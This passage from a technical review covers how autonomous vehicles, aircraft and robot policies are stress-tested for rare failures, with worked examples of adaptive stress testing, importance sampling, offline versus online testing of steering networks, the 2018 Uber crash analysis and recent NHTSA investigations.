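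The researchers kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, or 27,000 in total. ACAS X failed where TCAS did not in 28 runs, from 10 starting positions. The reverse search found 39 runs, from 22 starting positions, in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. The number of starting positions is the better comparison, because several runs from the same position can be nearly identical. Both counts agree with ordinary random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall. Developers can use the same method to check whether a new version of a policy fails in situations that the old version handled.

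### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Adaptive stress testing often finds crashes that the policy could not have prevented, and it tends to find the same kind repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, demonstrated both problems with two simulated cars approaching a crosswalk while two pedestrians tried to cross. In all 25 failures that the search returned, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

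Their remedy for repetition is to reward failures that differ from those already found. They divide the path of each run into the same number of segments, take the centre of each segment and average the distances between matching centres. The further a new failure lies from the earlier ones, the higher its reward. The results changed as follows:

| Type of failure | Standard reward | Reward for difference |
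|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving policy. The other 15 were still caused by pedestrians, so the reward for difference only partly solves the problem. It also weakens the link between a failure's score and its probability, because an unlikely failure can now score above a likely one if it looks different enough.

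To deal with unavoidable crashes, they count a collision only if the car broke a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets a minimum distance between cars. If both cars can brake equally hard at a rate a and react at once, a car travelling at speed v₁ behind one travelling at v₂ must keep a distance of

(v₁² − v₂²) / 2a.

With braking at 6.9 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 12.5 metres per second needs 2.4 metres more to stop than one travelling at 11.1. With the standard reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions found. With the rules added, the car had behaved improperly in every collision found, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

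These rules bring back some of the oracle problem. A program can detect a collision without a label, but people have to decide what a careful driver should have done, and their choice of braking limits and reaction times affects which collisions count as failures.

Rewarding likely disturbances may lead the search away from failures, because a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely ones. Rewarding the search for getting closer to a failure normally counteracts this, but some problems have no obvious measure of distance. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a method originally developed for difficult video games. The method stores promising points from earlier runs, returns to them by repeating the same disturbances and explores from there. In a crosswalk simulation without a distance measure, it found failures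 in scenarios where tree search and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning found none.

Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, reduce repetition in another way. Once their search has settled on one path to failure, they lower the reward at the step where the best action is most clearly better than the next best, so that the search will try other paths. They also combine an inaccurate simulator that needs little compute with an accurate one that needs much more. They tested the method only on a 4 × 4 grid, which is much simpler than a street or an airspace.

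### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

If a search measures how close each run came to failure, even safe runs provide useful feedback. If it records only whether each run failed, the search may run for days before it produces any useful feedback. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) address this problem by using failures that occurred while the policy was still being trained.

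The tests covered policies for two simulated tasks. One policy drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell over. The tester controlled only the starting condition (the track's shape or the body's initial pose), although other factors also varied from run to run.

The best humanoid policies failed about once in 110,000 runs, after about 300,000 runs of training. A predictor trained only on failures of the finished policy would have almost nothing to learn from. Earlier versions failed far more often, so Uesato and colleagues proceeded like this:

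1. During training, record the starting condition of each run, how far training had progressed, how much random noise was added to the actions, and whether the run failed.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability of failure from this information.
3. Apply it to the finished policy, which gives a predicted failure probability f(x) for every starting condition x.
4. To find a failure, draw many starting conditions at random (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid) and test only the one with the highest f(x). Repeat until a run fails.

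To estimate the failure rate, they sample more broadly. They draw a starting condition at random and test it with probability √f(x), so dangerous starts are tested more often but safe-looking ones are not excluded. The square root gives the most precise estimate if f is accurate and the same start can lead to different results. Importance sampling then corrects for the uneven selection. If cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f(x) over ordinary starting conditions, the estimate from n tests is

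(Z/n) Σ cᵢ/√f(xᵢ).

Suppose 99% of tracks are gentle, with a failure probability of 0.0001, and 1% have sharp bends, with a failure probability of 0.04. The true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0005, so 1,000 random tests would produce half a failure on average. If the predictor is accurate, √f is 0.01 for gentle tracks and 0.2 for sharp ones, and Z is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0119. About 17% of the tests now use sharp tracks, and around seven of them fail. Each failure adds 0.0119/0.2 ≈ 0.06 to the sum, so seven failures give an estimate of about 7 × 0.06/1,000 ≈ 0.0004.

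If the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous starts as safe, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. In this example, a single failure on a gentle track contributes 0.0119/0.01 = 1.19, which would raise the estimate from 0.0004 to 0.0016.

### How much the predictor saves

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to find one failure and how many it took to estimate the failure rate reliably. They called an estimate reliable if it had a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

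| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, random testing (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| One failure, with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
| **Median saving** | **198 times** | **3,100 times** |
| Reliable estimate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Reliable estimate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| **Saving** | **14 times** | **34 times** |

The savings are much smaller for estimates, which have to cover every kind of failure, than for finding one failure, which requires only one dangerous start. The gain in time is also smaller than the gain in runs. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so the whole process was about 61 times faster. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

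Random testing also gave a false sense of safety when the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. By the end, 36 of the 50 had never failed under random testing, so the researchers had no basis for choosing among those 36. The guided estimates led to a choice more than three times as reliable. The last version was not necessarily the safest, because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

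All of this depends on weaker versions failing in ways related to the finished policy's failures. If sharp bends are difficult for every version, the predictor can learn this from early crashes even if it wrongly estimates how often the finished policy crashes. But if the finished policy has a weakness that no earlier version showed, the predictor may give a low score to the starts that expose it, and the search will then rarely test them. Liu and colleagues' method, which ranks images with saved copies of a classifier, has a similar limitation.

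Failures during training are not always a reliable guide to later ones. Repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training revealed no failures in one of the five humanoid policies, so the researchers had to return to random testing. The driving policies no longer failed on any of the few old starts that were suitable for the test. The predictor worked better because it can generalise to new starts, but it learned from the same kind of history. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

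The driving policy received 15 numbers describing the car's position, its speed and the track, and the humanoid policy received 67 numbers about its body. Neither policy used a camera, so these experiments show how to find rare control failures, but not whether the method works when an error begins with a misread image.

### Tests of robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Newer robot policies do use cameras. A vision-language-action model takes images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the can", and returns movements for a robot arm. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in a simulator. Each test placed one of seven objects on a table, and the model failed if the robot did not grasp and lift it.

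They trained a simple predictor during the test itself, using the object's type, position and orientation. In one version of the method, each round generates several random scenes and sorts them by how much they differ from earlier tests. The simulator runs the most different scene that the predictor expects to fail, and the result helps to train the predictor for the next round. The table compares the best version for each model with random testing and with a method that only spreads the tests out:

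| Model | Random scenes | Spread-out scenes | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

The predictor accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since spreading out the tests added at most 1.5 percentage points. The extra failures also covered more object positions. For GR00T-N1.6, failing runs covered 83.0% of possible positions, up from 78.2%.

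These failures are common, however. Random testing of GR00T-N1.6 finds one in about three tries, compared with one in 110,000 for the humanoid policies. Kanwal and colleagues describe the result as a fall in the model's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but only the choice of scenes changed. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports failure rates above 88% on every task it used. When a policy fails that often, a developer has little need for a rare-event search and more need to know how many different faults the policy has.

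Seeing a robot drop a can is also not enough to identify the cause. The model may have misjudged where the can was, or located it correctly and moved the gripper badly. A detector's boxes show location errors directly, but a model that turns images straight into movements outputs no boxes to inspect.

Other recent work builds on the earlier methods. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a failure predictor in advance and corrects it during testing. It adjusts the predictions with importance-sampling weights when there is little test data and retrains the predictor when there is more. A poor initial predictor can still slow testing, much as unrepresentative early failures would misdirect the method of Uesato and colleagues. Adaptive stress testing is also still in use, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box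 Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to systems at sea.

### Cheap tests as a guide to expensive ones

Tests on a physical robot take time and can damage it, so developers want to learn as much as possible from tests that are easier to run. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use results from an easy-to-test system to choose tests for a harder-to-test one, called the target. They do not assume that a failure in the first system will also happen in the target.

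For a scenario under consideration, they look at similar scenarios nearby. A predictor trained on the few target tests estimates the risk ŷ for n of them, and the cheap system provides a risk score y for the same n and for k others. The combined estimate is

mean(ŷ) + β · [mean of y over the k others − mean of y over the n],

where β is larger when the two systems' results are more closely related. Suppose the predictor gives an average risk of 0.40, and the cheap system gives 0.50 on the same scenarios and 0.70 on the others. With β = 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50. If the two systems are unrelated, β is close to zero and the cheap results have almost no effect.

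The method then keeps scenarios with a high estimated risk but favours those unlike earlier tests. In a driving task, about 32% of the chosen scenarios were failures, compared with 21% to 23% of random ones. The simpler tests contributed little in this task. They replayed recorded drives, so the car's decisions did not change what happened next, and in the regions with failures their results correlated only weakly (about 0.15) with the predicted risk for the full simulation. On a four-legged robot, the method found severe failures that a competing method missed, though this comparison used only 30 target tests and two repetitions.

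### Which ideas from image testing carried over

Parashar and colleagues also applied their method to a perception system, which makes a direct comparison possible. The target tests used KITTI, a collection of real street recordings, and the cheap tests used a synthetic copy of the same scenes. The failure score measured how well the system covered the labelled vehicles. The table shows three versions of the method:

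| Version | Share of tests that were failures | Severe failures | Coverage of different scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without the synthetic scenes | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Without any rule favouring variety | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

The synthetic scenes helped because their results correlated at about 0.5 with the predicted risk on real images. Removing the rules that enforced variety produced more failures, but from a narrower range of scenes. Similarly, adaptive stress testing kept finding pedestrians who walked into stationary cars. The differences in severe failures are too small to support a conclusion.

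Failure predictors and importance sampling therefore work for both kinds of system, as the runway detector tested by Moss and colleagues also shows. Varied tests also matter for both, but the best way to achieve variety is less clear. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the hardest tasks and spreads its tests evenly if those reveal no failure. Kanwal and colleagues gained almost nothing from spreading tests alone, but their models failed so often that random tests were already effective.

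Coverage is also used to test control policies, but Kanwal and colleagues and *VLAMotor* measure coverage of trajectories instead of neurons. Trajectory coverage is easier to interpret because a developer can see, for example, that the robot has never had to reach the far left corner of the table. Metamorphic relations are still useful for robots, since a robot that lifts a can may have moved in an inconsistent or unsafe way that a check for success would miss.

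Methods that compare several models to decide which output is wrong are less useful when a program can detect the failure directly. Gradients are also harder to use, because following one from a collision back to the first disturbance requires a simulator that can calculate how each step affects the next. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled program with a hidden state. Lee, Uesato, Kanwal and their respective colleagues all searched without gradients through the simulator.

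The probability model is the hardest part to transfer to images. Lee and colleagues could build theirs from radar recordings of how aircraft move. Kanwal and colleagues placed objects at random on a table, so even the failure rates from their random scenes apply to that arrangement and not to a real kitchen or warehouse. A developer testing a detector on generated street scenes has the same problem.

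## When a perception error becomes a system failure

A driving system combines a detector with a control policy, so an error on one image does harm only if it changes what the car does. Many errors have no such effect. If the detector misses a pedestrian for one frame, the tracker can usually keep them on the list of objects until the detector finds them again. Longer gaps are more dangerous, and so are errors that mislead the software that predicts where objects will move.

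### Runs of missed frames

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the camera records ten frames a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second would be 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion.

In practice, misses often share a cause that lasts for seconds. Suppose a low sun shines into the camera during 8% of encounters with pedestrians. The detector then misses 90% of frames, compared with 3% in other encounters. Its overall miss rate is still about 10%:

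0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.03 ≈ 0.10.

But the chance of missing ten frames in a row is now about 0.08 × 0.90^10 ≈ 0.028, or 1 in 36. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 14 metres in the one second those frames cover.

A test on separate photographs would give the same recall in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester must record the longest run of misses for each pedestrian in labelled video.

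### Steering networks tested offline and online

Offline testing runs a network on fixed inputs that its outputs do not influence. Online testing puts the network into a running system or simulator, where its outputs change what it sees next. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two on Autumn and Chauffeur, two of the steering networks that DeepRoad had tested with artificial snow and rain. They added a third network, Komanda, in a larger study, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*

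The larger study used 90 simulated drives, which covered every pair of values of 32 attributes such as weather and road type. Each network faced every drive in two ways:

- **Offline.** The simulator produced a series of images, each with the correct steering angle. The network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees.
- **Online.** The network steered the simulated car. It passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

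The researchers chose the two limits so that a car at the angle limit drifts sideways by the distance limit within a driver's reaction time. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of that reaction time. If it points 2.5 degrees away from the lane's direction, it drifts 22.5 × sin 2.5° ≈ 1 metre sideways.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both |
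|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Offline testing revealed only 74 of the 224 online failures (33%), but 74 of the 76 drives with large offline errors also failed online. The other two came very close to the limit, and the researchers think the car would have crossed it on a longer road. Results were similar in the smaller study, which had 50 drives per network. All 48 drives with large offline errors failed online, and so did 39 of the 52 that passed offline.

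A large offline error is therefore a reliable warning, but it is less informative than it appears from these figures, because the networks failed 83% of all online tests in the larger study. The failure rate was 97% when the offline error was large and still 77% when the network passed offline.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to offline testing, because the offline result is an average over the whole drive, while the online result depends on the car's worst moment. A brief, sharp error barely changes the average but can push the car out of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the offline limit to 1.25 degrees changed the counts but left many disagreements, with offline results still more optimistic than online ones.

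The size of the gap depends heavily on the drives and the network. For Chauffeur, the two kinds of test disagreed on 34% of drives in the smaller study and 63% in the larger one. Chauffeur also tended to make larger errors on simulated images than on comparable recorded ones, so the simulator may have caused some of the network's failures.

Online tests can take 20 to 30 minutes per drive, so the researchers looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough. They used more than 700 drives and about 350 hours of simulation to derive rules that predict when offline and online results agree. The best rule, for Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, was right 71% of the time, so a developer who relied on it to skip online tests would often be misled.

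### How small errors add up

In one drive, every steering error was smaller than 1 degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. This can happen if small errors leave a car pointing 1 degree to the left, because at 30 kilometres per hour it then drifts about 15 centimetres a second and is 1.5 metres off centre after roughly ten seconds.

Steering errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out, while errors in one direction accumulate. The average absolute error ignores direction, so it can be the same in both cases. In an offline test, the next image comes from the correct position on the road, whatever steering angle the network chose. In an online test, each error affects where the next image is taken from. The camera may then show the road from a viewpoint that was rare in the training images, which came from a human driver who mostly kept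 to the lane.

These results come from networks that turn images directly into steering angles, not from object detectors. Ul Haq and colleagues expect their findings to apply to any driving-system network whose outputs affect its later inputs. They add that offline testing should be enough for a system that only warns the driver.

A detector's errors probably accumulate differently. Missing a pedestrian does not push the car sideways, and as the car approaches, the pedestrian grows larger in the image and becomes easier to detect. The detector can therefore find the pedestrian in a later frame, but each missed frame leaves less room to brake.

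### Image errors that push an aircraft off a taxiway

An online test can also search for the image errors that do the most harm. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway. The network receives one image a second from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, and returns a rudder command. A run counts as a failure if the aircraft strays more than 10 metres from the centreline.

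The network did well in ordinary tests. In 400 random runs under four kinds of cloud cover, the aircraft was never more than about a metre off the centreline after 20 seconds.

The researchers used adaptive stress testing, but choosing 128 pixel values at every step would have made the search far too large. For each image x, they therefore had a verification tool calculate the disturbance x̃ that changes the rudder command f the most:

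maximise f(x + x̃) − f(x), with no pixel changed by more than δ.

The tool can also find the largest change in the opposite direction, so the search has to choose only one number per step, which sets both the strength and direction of the push.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the search found no failure at a limit of 0.027. At 0.028, or about 7 of 255 brightness levels, it found a failure in which the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 images. At 0.035, pushing the aircraft steadily to the left was not enough, but the search found that turning it right and then sharply left took it past the edge. Looking for the largest error on each image separately would give no reason to try this sequence.

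Random disturbances were much less effective. The researchers drew 5,000 for each image and used the one that changed the rudder command most, but at the same limit of 0.035 the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

This also exposes a weakness in the method. It judges how likely a disturbance is only by its largest pixel change, so it treats a carefully designed pattern as no less likely than random noise of the same strength. A camera would almost never record such a pattern, so the sequences it finds are "most likely" only under this unrealistic model.

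The search's more useful finding was that the rudder command was easiest to disturb when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues repeated the test from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway if it crossed in a gap and stayed on the taxiway if it didn't. A developer can follow this up by testing disturbances that occur in practice, such as worn paint, skid marks or puddles near the gaps.

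### Weighting detection errors by their consequences

Online tests take a lot of resources, so an offline score that reflected how an error affects the car would be useful. Ordinary recall does not reflect this. If ten pedestrians are in view and a detector misses one, it scores 90% whether the one it misses is on a distant pavement or stepping into the road.

One remedy is to give each object i a weight wᵢ and calculate

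weighted recall = (sum of wᵢ over the objects found) / (sum of wᵢ over all objects).

If the pedestrian in the road has a weight of 10 and the other nine have weights of 1 each, missing the one in the road lowers the score to 9/19, or 47%, while missing one of the others lowers it only to 95%. MultiTest uses distance in a similar way when it counts missed cars. But distance is a crude guide to importance, because a pedestrian 10 metres away behind a fence may matter less than one 40 metres ahead in the car's lane.

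A more direct measure uses the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed. The tester runs it once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes, then compares the two plans. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 25 metres ahead. With the true boxes, the planner brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the detector misses the pedestrian, it keeps its speed:

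| Time | Distance with true boxes | Distance with detector's boxes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8.75 m | 10 m | 1.25 m |
| 2 s | 15 m | 20 m | 5 m |
| 3 s | 18.75 m | 30 m | 11.25 m |

The average difference is 5.8 metres. For a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement, the two plans would probably be identical and the difference zero. The measure also catches a false box that makes the car brake unnecessarily. Its weakness is that it depends on the planner. If a planner ignores pedestrians outside crosswalks, the measure doesn't penalise a detector for missing them.

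Evidence from steering networks suggests that the choice of offline score matters. Ul Haq and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues, which also found only a weak link between offline errors and driving performance. The link was stronger for average absolute error than for average squared error, and it improved when the test data included images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side. Squaring gives most of the weight to a few large errors, which may hide the long series of small ones that carries a car out of its lane. This result supports choosing scores by how well they predict driving performance, but the study did not test the planner-based measure.

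### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. People often say that the car failed to see her, and the headline of Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* gives that impression, although the article itself reports that the sensors detected her. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), established that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it repeatedly changed its classification:

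| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
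| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changes mattered because the system discarded an object's earlier positions when predicting its path whenever the object's class changed. Without those positions, it couldn't detect her steady movement towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow that lane. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the system could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

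The system had enough time to stop the car. Its limits allowed it to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and to increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 41 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour, a distance it covered in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have been early enough.

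The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop in time. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Even after that second, the design did not allow full braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

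An offline test could easily have understated this problem. A recall metric that ignores class labels, as CODA's does, would have counted the woman as found. A metric that checks labels would have recorded the wrong classes, but not that each change of class erased her recorded path. A tester would have had to run detection, tracking and prediction together on a sequence to find the fault. The car also used radar and lidar, so the crash is weak evidence of how well a camera-only detector would have done.

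Perception was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the operator probably caused the crash by looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. It also criticised Uber's poor safety culture, including its decision to switch off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow, even when braking can't prevent a collision.

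### Investigations and recalls in 2025 and 2026

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, performs in poor visibility. The system is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view and warn the driver. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), it did not do so until immediately before impact, if at all, in the crashes the regulator reviewed. The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

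These crashes resemble the glare example, in which one cause produces a long run of misses. The system also failed to recognise in time that its detections had become unreliable, a second error that a test counting only missed objects does not measure. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. According to the NHTSA document, gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so there were probably more than nine such crashes.

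In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. In July NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. The letter does not conclude that the vehicles have a defect. Detection distance affects whether a car can stop in time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs at least 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it will hit a stationary vehicle that it first detects at 50 metres unless it can steer around it.

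The robotaxi company Zoox has issued recalls over both prediction and perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 vehicles whose software could wrongly predict another vehicle's movement, a problem closer to the one in the Uber crash than to a missed object. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and nobody was hurt.

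Smoke has no fixed outline and is rarely one of a detector's classes, so a test that scores boxes around vehicles and people may not reveal that a car fails to respond to it. Zoox found no other such event in its records and released updated software on 15 July, less than four weeks after the incident.
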